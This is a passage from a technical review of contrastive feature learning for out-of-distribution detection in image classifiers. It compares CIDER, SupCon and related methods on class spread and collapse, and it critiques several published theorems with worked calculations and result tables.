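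### What the uniformity loss misses

Suppose each of C equally large classes collapses to a single point, and the points are equally far apart, an arrangement called a simplex. A share 1/C of all pairs has the same class and distance zero, so these pairs contribute a Gaussian potential of 1 each. All other pairs have a squared distance of $2C/(C-1)$. At t = 2 the uniformity loss is then

$$\log\left[\frac{1}{C}+\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)e^{-4C/(C-1)}\right].$$

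| Number of classes | Contribution of same-class pairs | Contribution of other pairs | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0106 | −2.20 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0174 | −3.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0182 | −3.95 |

The value for a thousand classes is within 0.05 of the score for perfectly uniform features in 2,048 dimensions (about −4.00), which is why total collapse barely changed the score in the earlier thousand-class example. Same-class pairs dominate the average only when 1/C exceeds $e^{-4}$, or when there are fewer than about 55 classes.

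With ten classes, the uniformity loss is highly sensitive to spread, but mostly to spread within classes. Ten collapsed classes whose centres are 75.5 degrees apart have a loss of −1.93. Moving the centres to the largest equal spacing, 96.4 degrees, lowers the loss by 0.27. Then loosening the classes until two members of the same class have an average similarity of 0.86 lowers it by roughly another 0.48. A training method that only minimised the uniformity loss would therefore gain more from loosening the classes than from separating their centres, although loosening leaves less room around each class.

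### Three training losses on CIFAR-10

Ming and colleagues designed their training method, CIDER, to control the two kinds of spread separately. Its compactness term pulls each feature towards its own class centre and away from the other centres. Its spread term is the one in Theorem 1, with class centres in place of individual features.

They compared CIDER with supervised contrastive training (SupCon) and with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For each network they measured the average angle between class centres, the average angle between a feature and its own centre, and a separation score. The score, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, compares how close familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie to their nearest class centre. A higher score means that the unfamiliar inputs are further away. If the class means all have about the same length, the last three columns of the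 table follow from the first two by the identity above.

| Training loss | Angle between centres | Angle to own centre | Separation | W | B | Squared length of overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The class centres were further apart in each successive network, and so were the unfamiliar inputs. Tightness within classes hardly changed between SupCon and CIDER. Most of the extra between-class variance came from a reduction in the overall mean. SupCon's features all leaned towards a shared direction, and CIDER reduced this shared component by more than half. The trade-off between within-class variance (W) and between-class variance (B) that holds at zero mean therefore explains little of CIDER's advantage.

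The same angles give approximate uniformity losses of −2.21 for cross-entropy, −2.35 for SupCon and −2.55 for CIDER. Very different arrangements can have nearly the same loss. Ten fully collapsed, evenly spaced classes have a loss of −2.20, almost equal to that of the cross-entropy network, which has loose classes and crowded centres.

Separation was larger for far inputs than for near ones. With CIDER, it was 51.7 degrees on house numbers and 31.4 degrees on CIFAR-100, compared with 37.7 and 23.9 degrees with SupCon.

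This ordering comes from only three networks, and two measurements would put three networks in the same order one time in six by chance. The three losses also differ in more than the spread they produce. CIDER's larger separation barely improved detection on CIFAR-10. Its average AUROC was 97.26%, against 97.22% for SupCon with the k-th neighbour score and 97.38% with the Mahalanobis score. CIDER had the lowest FPR95, at 12.95% against 13.66% and 14.56% for SupCon, but its FPR95 varied by 1.31 points between training runs. The separation score compares averages, whereas AUROC depends on how many familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and with SupCon very few did already.

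On CIFAR-100, where there was more room for improvement, CIDER lowered the average FPR95 of the k-th neighbour score from 60.22% to 46.89% and raised AUROC from 86.14% to 87.67%.

### Taking the loss apart

To find out which term mattered, Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 with each term alone and with both. The table gives the AUROC on each unfamiliar dataset and the classification accuracy on familiar images.

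| Unfamiliar data | Compactness term alone | Spread term alone | Both | Change from adding spread to compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 79.63% | 54.76% | 73.43% | −6.20 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 85.75% | 69.81% | 96.33% | +10.58 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 84.45% | 54.99% | 82.98% | −1.47 |
| Textures | 87.21% | 44.26% | 90.42% | +3.21 |
| House numbers | 91.33% | 46.48% | 95.16% | +3.83 |
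| Average | 85.67% | 54.06% | 87.67% | +1.99 |
| Classification accuracy | 75.19% | 2.03% | 75.35% | +0.16 |

Training for spread alone doesn't work, because nothing ties an image to its class. The network classified about 2% of images correctly, where chance is 1%, and its detection of unfamiliar inputs was close to guessing.

The whole two-point rise in the average comes from LSUN. Across the other four datasets, adding the spread term lowered AUROC by 0.16 points on average, and by more than six points on Places365. The table therefore doesn't fully support Ming and colleagues' conclusion that between-class spread is key to detection.

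These differences are also hard to tell from chance. Over three training runs of the full method, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.03 points, and the AUROC on Places365 alone had a standard deviation of 3.90 points. Chance could explain part of the drop on Places365 and a good part of the average gain.

CIFAR-100 has classes for forests, mountains, roads and houses, so a model may place many Places365 photographs near a familiar class, where wider gaps between classes cannot help detect them. That would explain why detection did not improve on Places365 but not why it got worse, and LSUN, where detection improved most, also consists of scenes.

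The comparison also doesn't isolate tightness, because the compactness term already spreads the classes by pushing each feature away from the wrong class centres. Ming and colleagues point out that this produces a moderate between-class spread, enough to classify as well as SupCon does. The experiment therefore measures the effect of *additional* spread when the classes are already apart.

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a similar test on sensor recordings and other sequences. They trained one network per dataset in a large public archive and used the other datasets as unfamiliar data. Near inputs came from datasets with the same type of signal. Their basic loss compares normalised features with class centres, much like the compactness term. Adding CIDER's separation term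 to the version they were building on lowered near AUROC with the nearest-neighbour score from 95.69% to 93.78% and barely changed far AUROC, which went from 95.60% to 95.71%. They dropped the term, along with a separate tightness term that had made almost no difference.

The full comparison includes CIDER and SupCon and covers two archives with 158 datasets in total. With a nearest-neighbour score, near AUROC on single-channel recordings was 92.78% for CIDER and 93.14% for SupCon. On recordings with several channels, it was 92.74% for CIDER and 91.62% for SupCon. CIDER's advantage on CIFAR-100 images does not carry over reliably to these recordings.

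### The average angle does not measure evenness

The figure of 87.5 degrees for CIDER is an average over all pairs of centres, and an average cosine has the weakness that earlier ruled it out as a measure of uniformity. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ are the centres, all of length 1, and $\bar\mu$ is their average, the mean cosine between different centres is

$$\frac{C\,\|\bar\mu\|^2-1}{C-1}.$$

The mean cosine between class centres depends only on how well the centres balance around the origin. If five of ten classes are centred at the north pole and the other five at the south pole, the centres balance and the mean cosine is −1/9, equivalent to an angle of 96.4 degrees. This is the lowest possible value, and it is the same as for ten evenly spaced centres, even though the five classes at each pole share one point.

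CIDER's training loss would penalise this arrangement. At its temperature of 0.1, the spread term is 9.2 for the two poles and −1.1 for the simplex, because the exponential gives the closest pairs most of the weight. The weakness is in the reported average, which hides crowding that the smallest angle between any two centres would reveal.

A later comparison shows that the average angle can mean little. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces HamOS, which generates artificial outliers during training. It starts from points midway between neighbouring class centres and moves them, by a guided random walk on the sphere, towards places far from the familiar features. Training then pushes the network to keep these points away from every class. The paper also reports angles for HamOS and four other methods. It does not name the familiar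 dataset for these angles, but the dataset must be CIFAR-10, because with 100 classes the average angle between centres cannot exceed 90.6 degrees. The last column gives each method's AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over the same five unfamiliar datasets.

| Training method | Angle between centres | Angle to own centre | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 53.7° | 15.9° | 20.6° | 94.85% |
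| CIDER | 95.5° | 34.7° | 59.0° | 95.76% |
| NPOS (artificial outliers) | 90.6° | 31.9° | 70.5° | 96.61% |
| PALM (several centres per class) | 93.7° | 40.9° | 53.1° | 90.54% |
| HamOS | 86.5° | 34.7° | 78.7° | 97.11% |

CIDER's centres were the most widely spread, almost to the maximum, but its AUROC was only third best. PALM's centres were nearly as far apart, and its detection was the worst. SupCon's centres were far closer together than any other method's, yet its AUROC was within a point of CIDER's, probably because its classes were also by far the tightest. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between centre spread and AUROC is −0.2. The paper calls between-class spread and compactness "not straightforward metrics" for telling familiar from unfamiliar data.

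Each of these networks started as a trained classifier and was trained for only 20 more epochs. Ming and colleagues trained theirs differently, so the angles in the two tables are not comparable. HamOS and NPOS also train on artificial outliers, which directly affects where the features of unfamiliar inputs land. This may be why they did best even though their class centres were not the most widely separated.

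On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the advantage of extra spread depended on the detection score. In the same paper's comparison, CIDER reached an average AUROC of 84.88%, while SupCon reached 81.44% with the k-th neighbour score and 85.41% with the Mahalanobis score. SupCon also classified familiar images more accurately, at 76.5% against 73.1% for CIDER.

### A theory of centre spread

In 2025 Zou, Wan and colleagues, in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offered a theoretical reason to maximise centre spread. Their main theorem states that for any distance-based score the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted satisfies

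$$\mathrm{FPR}\propto\frac{\hat r_n}{\hat r_o},$$

where $\hat r_n$ is the average distance of a feature from its class mean and $\hat r_o$ the average distance between class means. Halving the within-class distance, or doubling the distance between classes, would then halve the error.

Neither quantity depends on where unfamiliar inputs land. In the octahedron example, the detector accepted every unfamiliar feature that fell on a class centre and rejected every one in the middle of a gap, with either width of cap. The ratio differs greatly between the two caps but the error is the same, so the theorem can be true only under some assumption about the unfamiliar features that its statement leaves out.

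The threshold in the theory also differs from the one engineers use. Zou and colleagues set it at

$$\tau_\alpha=\mathbb{E}[S]-\frac{\sigma(S)}{\sqrt{\alpha}},$$

where S is the score of a familiar input, σ(S) its standard deviation and α the tolerated share of wrongly rejected familiar inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, this threshold is safe for any distribution of scores. At α = 0.05 it lies 4.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores followed a Gaussian, 1.6 standard deviations would be enough, so the theory describes a detector that accepts far more inputs than the usual one.

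Their second theorem concerns the best arrangement of K unit-length centres. It bounds the summed squared distances:

$$\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2\le K^2 .$$

The sum equals $K^2(1-\|\bar\mu\|^2)$, so any centres that average to zero reach the bound, including the two-pole arrangement. Zou and colleagues state that only the simplex, where every pair has cosine −1/(K−1), reaches it, which is true for two or three classes but not for four or more.

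Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the class centres before training starts. They adjust the centres to minimise a loss that penalises the squared difference between each pair's cosine and −1/(K−1), and only the simplex minimises this loss. Training then keeps the centres fixed and pulls every feature towards the centre of its class. CIDER instead updates its centres throughout training as moving averages of the features, and Zou and colleagues argue that it can settle in a suboptimal arrangement.

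With the k-th neighbour score, their method reached an average FPR95 of 43.52% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.89% for CIDER. AUROC was 87.82% against 87.39%, a difference smaller than CIDER's variation between runs. With the Mahalanobis score, FPR95 was 44.61% against 49.37%, and AUROC was 89.01% against 87.98%. An epoch took 50 seconds, compared with 131 for CIDER.

The gain in AUROC may be modest partly because 128 dimensions offer plenty of room for 100 centres. Random directions are 90 degrees apart on average, and the simplex increases this only to 90.6. The simplex mainly keeps centres from being placed close together, since a randomly placed centre typically has another within about 77 degrees. Fixing the centres in advance also makes training more stable, and the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of wider spacing.

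### A bound that moves the wrong way

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They study networks that learn new classes in stages without keeping old images, where the classes of one stage count as unfamiliar to another. They assume that the k familiar classes and the T unfamiliar groups all follow Gaussians with the same covariance. The score of an input is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one at each familiar class mean, and D is the average score of familiar inputs minus that of unfamiliar ones. Their theorem states that

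$$D\le\frac{k}{2T}\sum_{t}d(\mu_{\mathrm{out},t},\mu_{\mathrm{in},i_0})+\frac12\sum_i d(\mu_{\mathrm{in},i_0},\mu_{\mathrm{in},i}),$$

where d is the Mahalanobis distance and $i_0$ marks the familiar class nearest to the unfamiliar group in question. The second sum grows as the classes move apart, which Wang, Guo and colleagues take as a reason to separate them.

An upper bound limits the size of the gap but does not guarantee that a gap exists. Here it often does not limit the size either. The score can never exceed k, so once the unfamiliar groups lie two units from the nearest class, the right-hand side exceeds any possible value of D.

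Their assumptions allow an exact calculation, which shows what separation does. In n dimensions, with equally common classes,

$$D=2^{-n/2}\left[\frac1k\sum_{i,j}e^{-d(\mu_{\mathrm{in},i},\,\mu_{\mathrm{in},j})^2/4}-\frac1T\sum_{t,i}e^{-d(\mu_{\mathrm{out},t},\,\mu_{\mathrm{in},i})^2/4}\right].$$

Take two familiar classes and one unfamiliar group. The table gives the value of the bracket for two places where the group could lie.

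| Distance between the two classes | Unfamiliar group midway between them | Unfamiliar group very far from both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.19 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

If the unfamiliar group lies between the classes, moving them apart turns a negative gap into a large positive one. Ming and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue for wide spacing. If the group is far away, the gap shrinks slightly as the classes separate, because each familiar input loses the contribution of the other class. Detection is still easy at every distance in the table. Class separation therefore helps for unfamiliar inputs that land between the classes, but the familiar features don't determine whether inputs land there, so this has to be assumed.

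Wang, Guo and colleagues assign each class a direction perpendicular to all the others, and generate new perpendicular directions when new classes arrive. The class centres are then 90 degrees apart, slightly less than the maximum of 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 for a hundred, but the old centres can stay in place as classes are added, until there are as many classes as dimensions.

### Centres that follow meaning

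Even spacing puts all class centres equally far apart, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck". *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) instead places the centres according to a hierarchy of the classes. If "cat" and "dog" both belong to "animal", they are two steps apart in the hierarchy, while "cat" and "truck" are four steps apart, by way of "animal", the top of the hierarchy and "vehicle". The method moves the centres until their distances match these steps as closely as possible, then trains the network to bring each image close to the centre of its class.

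The centres lie inside a ball with hyperbolic geometry, in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. A point at radius x has distance $2\tanh^{-1}(x)$ from the middle, which is 1.1 at a radius of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.99. This leaves room for many specific classes near the edge, while general categories such as "animal" lie closer to the middle. An extra penalty keeps categories at the same level of the hierarchy at the same radius, because small branches otherwise drift inwards. Kasarla and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to land between the classes if they resemble some of them and near the middle if they resemble none.

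They report better detection than earlier methods across 13 datasets and 13 scores, and better results than contrastive methods that use centres on the sphere. The hierarchy gives the method information that CIDER lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unequal spacing. The results still count against the idea that the most even arrangement of centres must be best for detection.

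## How too much alignment erases the signs of novelty

Alignment tightens classes, which usually helps a distance-based detector because tight classes leave more of the sphere free for unfamiliar inputs. But alignment also trains the network to ignore whatever differs between the members of a positive pair, and the same kind of difference may be what makes an unfamiliar input stand out.

A small calculation shows both effects. Suppose that along one direction familiar features scatter with standard deviation σ, and unfamiliar features scatter equally widely around a point at distance Δ. A detector that scores inputs by their position along this direction has

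$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With Δ = 2σ this is 92%. If training halves σ and leaves Δ alone, AUROC rises to 99.8%. If training halves Δ and leaves σ alone, it falls to 76%. If both shrink equally, it stays at 92%, although a plain distance score may then lose the difference among larger ones in other directions. Much of the disagreement about alignment can be read as a disagreement about which of the two shrinks faster.

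### Ignoring what the alterations change

Suppose a sorting machine is trained on photographs of red apples, and the alterations used in training include a colour change strong enough to turn a red apple green. A perfectly aligned network gives red and green apples of the same shape the same feature, so a detector that uses only this feature cannot flag the green ones.

Real networks only partly reach this state, and the backbone stays further from it than the head, as Chen and colleagues showed with a rotation test.

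Tack and colleagues' networks were worse at detecting unfamiliar images when rotated copies served as positive pairs. Those images showed other kinds of object, so the drop suggests that orientation helps a network tell objects apart. It is not a direct test of the effect, because it does not measure how well a detector finds an image that is unfamiliar only in its orientation.

An engineer who expects unfamiliar inputs to have odd colours can leave colour changes out of training.

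### When the loss favours class collapse

In supervised contrastive training, two different dogs form a positive pair, so the loss also rewards the network for ignoring breed, coat and build. At the extreme, called class collapse, all dogs have the same feature. A wolf, unseen in training, may then get a feature close to theirs.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out when the loss favours this outcome. They study the mixture

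$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{self}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$ pulls together different images of a class and $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ pulls together copies of one image. Both push all other features apart. Take m classes with n images each. Lee and colleagues prove that, if the sphere has enough dimensions, the best arrangement has one cosine similarity s for all pairs within a class and one similarity b for all pairs from different classes. The features also balance around the origin, so s determines b. In the simplest case, with one version of each image, the loss becomes

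$$\mathcal L(s)=-\frac{(1-\alpha)s+\alpha}{\tau}+\log\left(e^{1/\tau}+(n-1)e^{s/\tau}+(m-1)n\,e^{b/\tau}\right).$$

Raising s lowers the first term at the constant rate (1−α)/τ and raises the logarithm at a rate that grows with s. The class collapses if the first effect is still at least as strong as the second when s reaches 1. For large n, comparing the two rates at s = 1 shows that the class keeps some spread exactly when

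$$\alpha>\frac{m}{m-1+E},\qquad E=\exp\left(\frac{m}{(m-1)\tau}\right).$$

With ten classes, the threshold is 0.804 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.549 at 0.5. At 0.1, a common choice, E is about 67,000 and the threshold drops to 0.00015, so a tiny share of the self-supervised loss is enough. Small batches raise the threshold. With ten images per class in each batch, the full formula gives 0.10 at a temperature of 0.1.

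The threshold always lies above 1/n, so the purely supervised loss, with α = 0, favours collapse at every temperature. Counting an image's own copies as ordinary members of its class doesn't prevent this, because it amounts to setting α = 1/n. Trained networks may still not reach the optimum. Ming and colleagues' SupCon network on CIFAR-10 had a within-class variance of about 0.14.

The measured within-class variance of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 matched the theory, even though the proof requires far more than their 128 dimensions. Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 and tested how well a linear classifier on the backbone features performed on eleven other datasets.

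| Share of self-supervised loss (α) | Within-class variance at the head | Average accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

A moderate spread scored best, but near-total collapse at the head lowered the score by only one point. The backbone evidently kept much of the variety that the head had dropped. These tests measure transfer to new labels, but a feature that helps a classifier learn new categories may not help a detector that has no examples of them.

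### Learned early, then lost

The mixture analysis describes the features of the training images, but detection depends on what happens to new images, which Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) study in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*. They build artificial inputs from separate components for the class (dog or cat), the subclass (fluffy or not) and an irrelevant feature such as the background, plus noise. They then analyse a linear network trained with a variant of the contrastive loss.

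Every solution that minimises the supervised loss gives all training images of a class the same feature. Yet some of these solutions still separate fluffy dogs from smooth ones almost perfectly on new images. This is possible because the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training images, so the network can use the noise in each training image to cancel the effect of fluffiness on its feature. New images have different noise, which doesn't cancel this effect, so their features still vary with fluffiness.

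By contrast, the solution with the smallest weights doesn't respond to the subclass component at all, and no linear classifier can recover the subclass from its features. Gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions, so Xue and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm contributes to collapse on new images and that the loss alone cannot explain it.

Xue and colleagues also prove that gradient descent learns some subclass features early in training. In a simulation, the four combinations of class and subclass formed separate groups by epoch 45, and the two groups within each class later merged. They did not prove that this unlearning occurs. The simulation, which used 2,000 input dimensions and 5,000 examples, also falls outside their theorems, which require the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the number of altered examples.

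If deep networks lose subclass features in the same order, detection of unfamiliar inputs close to the training data should peak before training ends, and a network saved midway might detect them better than the final one. Yousef and colleagues saw detection peak early in one-class training, but the features there were spreading out, so the cause was different.

### A penalty on distance from the class centre

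In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested the effect of tightness directly by training on CIFAR-10 with centre loss, a term that grows with the distance between each feature and its class centre, and so pulls the features of each class together. The detector computes a normalised Mahalanobis distance from features at two depths of a ResNet-18, and a small network combines this distance with two other signals. That network was trained on familiar images, random noise and 5,000 photographs of house numbers. Ray tested the detector on other house-number images, so it had already seen unfamiliar data of the same kind.

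| Unfamiliar data | AUROC with centre loss | AUROC without centre loss |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| Random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average | 93.66% | 94.83% |

Detection was better without the penalty on all three datasets, while classification accuracy was slightly higher with it (93.40% against 93.11%). Each column comes from a single training run. Ray repeated only the version with centre loss. Over five runs, its average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points and reached 94.48% in the best run, so a gap of 1.17 points could easily be chance.

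Ray suggests that very tight features make the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score unreliable. This fits the measurements better than Ray's other suggestion, that centre loss squeezes the region between the classes. With centre loss, the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5, so the gaps grew relative to the classes.

### Fewer directions in which to differ

Collapse also reduces the number of dimensions along which features vary. The means of C classes differ along at most C−1 directions. If within-class spread vanishes, familiar features vary only along these directions, even if the feature space has 2,048 dimensions.

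The effective rank measures how many directions the features really use. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right).$$

Ten directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 10. If one direction holds 99% of the variance and the other nine share the rest, it is about 1.1.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that the loss of dimensions is worst when all training images come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. They illustrate this with a linear network whose inputs are $x=y\,a+s$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that distinguishes the two classes, and $s$ is everything unrelated to the label. Responding to directions other than $a$ increases weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights,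 without improving classification, so the best network responds only to $a$. If the input then changes by some $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, for example when a street scene replaces a tissue slide, the feature doesn't move. Familiar variation and novel displacement in that direction have both shrunk to zero, so no score computed from the feature can detect the change.

To test how far this happens in practice, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on each of eight single-domain datasets, including tissue, satellite images, clothing, food and rocks. On six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. For example, the network trained on six classes of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2. The networks trained on rocks and household waste, where images vary much more within each class, kept far higher ranks.

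A theorem in the same work is meant to explain why nearest-neighbour scores then fail. It bounds the average difference between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by ε + 4r², where ε is the difference between the two groups within the class directions and r² limits the average squared length of the part of each feature outside those directions. The bound can't be right as stated. If all familiar features coincide and every unfamiliar feature lies at distance r from them, perpendicular to the class directions, then ε is 0 and the scores differ by r, which exceeds 4r² whenever r is below 0.25. The scores also separate the two groups perfectly in this example (AUROC is 100%), however small r is.

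Real networks seem to shrink the sign of novelty without removing it. On the six strongly collapsed datasets, unfamiliar features had more length outside the class directions than familiar ones in 28 of 30 training splits. The Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the scatter of familiar features, so it can still detect this difference. That may be why it did better than the nearest-neighbour score on far inputs.

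The table gives the average AUROC over the eight datasets. The near inputs come from classes left out of training, and the far ones include digits, house numbers, scenes and chest X-rays. AUROC is the safer figure to compare here because Yang and colleagues define FPR95 with unfamiliar inputs as the positives.

| Unfamiliar data and score | Cross-entropy | SupCon | Cross-entropy with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
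| Far, Mahalanobis | 91.21% | 85.85% | 95.57% |
| Far, nearest neighbour | 87.44% | 82.66% | 92.41% |
| Near, Mahalanobis | 72.35% | 60.15% | 77.57% |
| Near, nearest neighbour | 72.18% | 72.68% | 72.93% |

SupCon was clearly worse than ordinary cross-entropy training in three of the four rows. The teacher in the last column is DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied image collection. Yang and colleagues remove from each teacher feature the directions that separate the familiar classes. They then train the new network to predict what remains through a small extra head, which they discard after training. This raised the effective rank from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images.

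The gain may not come entirely from the restored dimensions, because the teacher also contributes features learned from other kinds of image. When the network being trained was itself a pretrained DINOv2, its Mahalanobis AUROC on far inputs rose only from 91.36% to 91.99%. The frozen teacher alone reached 99.63% on far inputs but only 62.31% on near ones, because it had not learned to distinguish the classes.

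### Small differences and the choice of score

Training on varied images also concentrates the variance in a few directions. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio of the variance in the leading directions to the variance in all the others. For a WideResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, the ratio was 28 on CIFAR-10 and 490 on CIFAR-100.

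This can mislead a distance score, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose familiar features have a standard deviation of 1 along a leading direction and 0.05 along a minor one, and unfamiliar features are shifted by 0.25 along the minor direction. The average squared distance from the centre is nearly the same for familiar inputs (1.00) and unfamiliar ones (1.07). If distance along each direction is instead divided by the familiar standard deviation in that direction, the averages become 2 and 27.

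Peng and colleagues therefore split each normalised feature into a leading part and a remainder. They compute a nearest-neighbour distance for each part, rescale each distance by its typical size among the training images, and average the two. The table compares the FPR95 of this split score with that of three others on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's outputs, so it is high when at least one class receives a large output.

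| Unfamiliar data | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Split score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01% | 31.3% | 100.0% | 2.3% |
| House numbers | 87.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Textures | 85.3% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 35.6% |
| Average of seven datasets | 50.6% | 36.8% | 72.1% | 26.7% |

Peng and colleagues present the handwritten digits as a case that existing methods miss, but the energy score flagged nearly all of them. The Mahalanobis score missed every one, so rescaling by the scatter of the familiar data doesn't guarantee detection. The digits are mostly black, so short features may explain these misses, as with Müller and Hein's plain black images.

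The split score doesn't help on every dataset. With a DenseNet, another convolutional design, it lowered the average FPR95 over seven datasets from 23.4% with the plain nearest-neighbour score to 17.6%, but raised FPR95 on house numbers from 17.5% to 25.1%. On ImageNet, it lowered the average from 57.1% to 54.6%, but raised FPR95 on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult dataset, from 64.9% to 74.5%.

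Peng and colleagues prove that the error of a rescaled score vanishes as the familiar scatter goes to zero, provided the gap between the average familiar and unfamiliar scores stays above a fixed size. In the linear example of Yang and colleagues, that gap also vanishes. Both results are consistent with the calculation at the start of the section, but they make different assumptions about Δ.

### Experiments in which collapse helps

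Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that stronger collapse goes with better detection and worse transfer. They trained three kinds of network on ImageNet-100. In each, a penalty kept the backbone features varied, and a two-layer projector between the backbone and the classifier encouraged collapse. They fixed the projector's weights in a simplex arrangement and scaled its output to length 1.

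They then compared the two places in the network on eight unfamiliar datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. Their collapse measure compares within-class with between-class scatter, and lower values mean tighter classes. The transfer error is the error of a classifier trained on the features to recognise the new categories.

| Network | Place | Collapse measure | FPR95 (energy score) | Transfer error |
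|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Backbone | 2.175 | 87.62% | 41.85% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10% | 66.36% |
| ResNet-18 | Backbone | 1.762 | 86.17% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70% | 63.08% |
| Small vision transformer | Backbone | 5.769 | 90.89% | 52.63% |
| Small vision transformer | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16% | 63.53% |

In all three networks, the projector detected unfamiliar inputs better than the backbone but transferred worse. Across the layers of VGG17, the collapse measure and the detection error had a correlation of 0.77. But layers differ in more than collapse. The projector is also closer to the classifier, and it classified familiar images more accurately than the backbone.

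Comparisons at the same place in the network are less consistent. Among five versions of the projector tested on VGG17, the one-layer projector had slightly tighter classes than the two-layer one (0.375 against 0.393) but a higher FPR95 (87.37% against 65.10%). Across all five, the rank correlation between the collapse measure and the error is −0.3, so tighter classes went with slightly worse detection, but five versions are too few to establish a trend in either direction. For the vision transformer, the full method had a lower FPR95 than a standard network (83.16% against 90.17%), although its classes were looser (2.748 against 2.467).

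Length normalisation is the other main evidence that collapse helps. In Harun and colleagues' test, scaling the projector's output to length 1 tightened the classes from 0.579 to 0.393 and lowered FPR95 from 68.93% to 65.10%. They cite Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) for the finding that normalising features during training induces neural collapse and improves detection, and Ray describes the study the same way. Yang and colleagues cite it for the claim that features close to neural collapse harm detection and that normalisation partly reverses the harm. The study's title, *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, fits the first description better. Normalisation also removes feature length from the classifier's calculation, so better detection doesn't prove that collapse was the cause.

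### Why the results conflict

Whether the unfamiliar inputs are near or far explains little of the conflict. Peng and colleagues compared SupCon with cross-entropy using the nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-10, SupCon lowered the average FPR95 from 30.3% to 10.9% and was better on all seven unfamiliar datasets of digits, letters, textures and scenes. In the single-domain tests, the same loss with the same type of score worsened detection of far inputs.

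The breadth of the training data is a likelier explanation. A network needs features for colour, outline and background to separate frogs from trucks and ships, and a page of digits will disturb some of these even if each class is tightly clustered. It needs few of them to separate tissue types. This remains a hypothesis because the two comparisons also differ in other ways. For example, Yang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the broadest training set, SupCon lowered the average FPR95 from 57.1% to 42.7% but was worse on two of the seven datasets.

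The choice of layer affects detection, but studies differ on which layer works better. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the backbone gave better detection than the contrastive head, whereas Harun and colleagues found that a projector gave better detection than the backbone. However, their projector feeds a classifier and is not a contrastive head, and they used the energy score, which depends on the classifier's outputs.

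The choice of score also explains part of the conflict. Harun and colleagues used only the energy score, while most of the evidence of harm comes from distance scores. The energy score works when an unfamiliar input produces weak outputs for every class, which tight classes may encourage. A distance score works when the input differs from its neighbours in some direction, and collapse removes such directions. Peng and colleagues' results for digits and house numbers show how completely the ranking of scores can reverse between two unfamiliar datasets on a single network.

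### Keeping variety within a class

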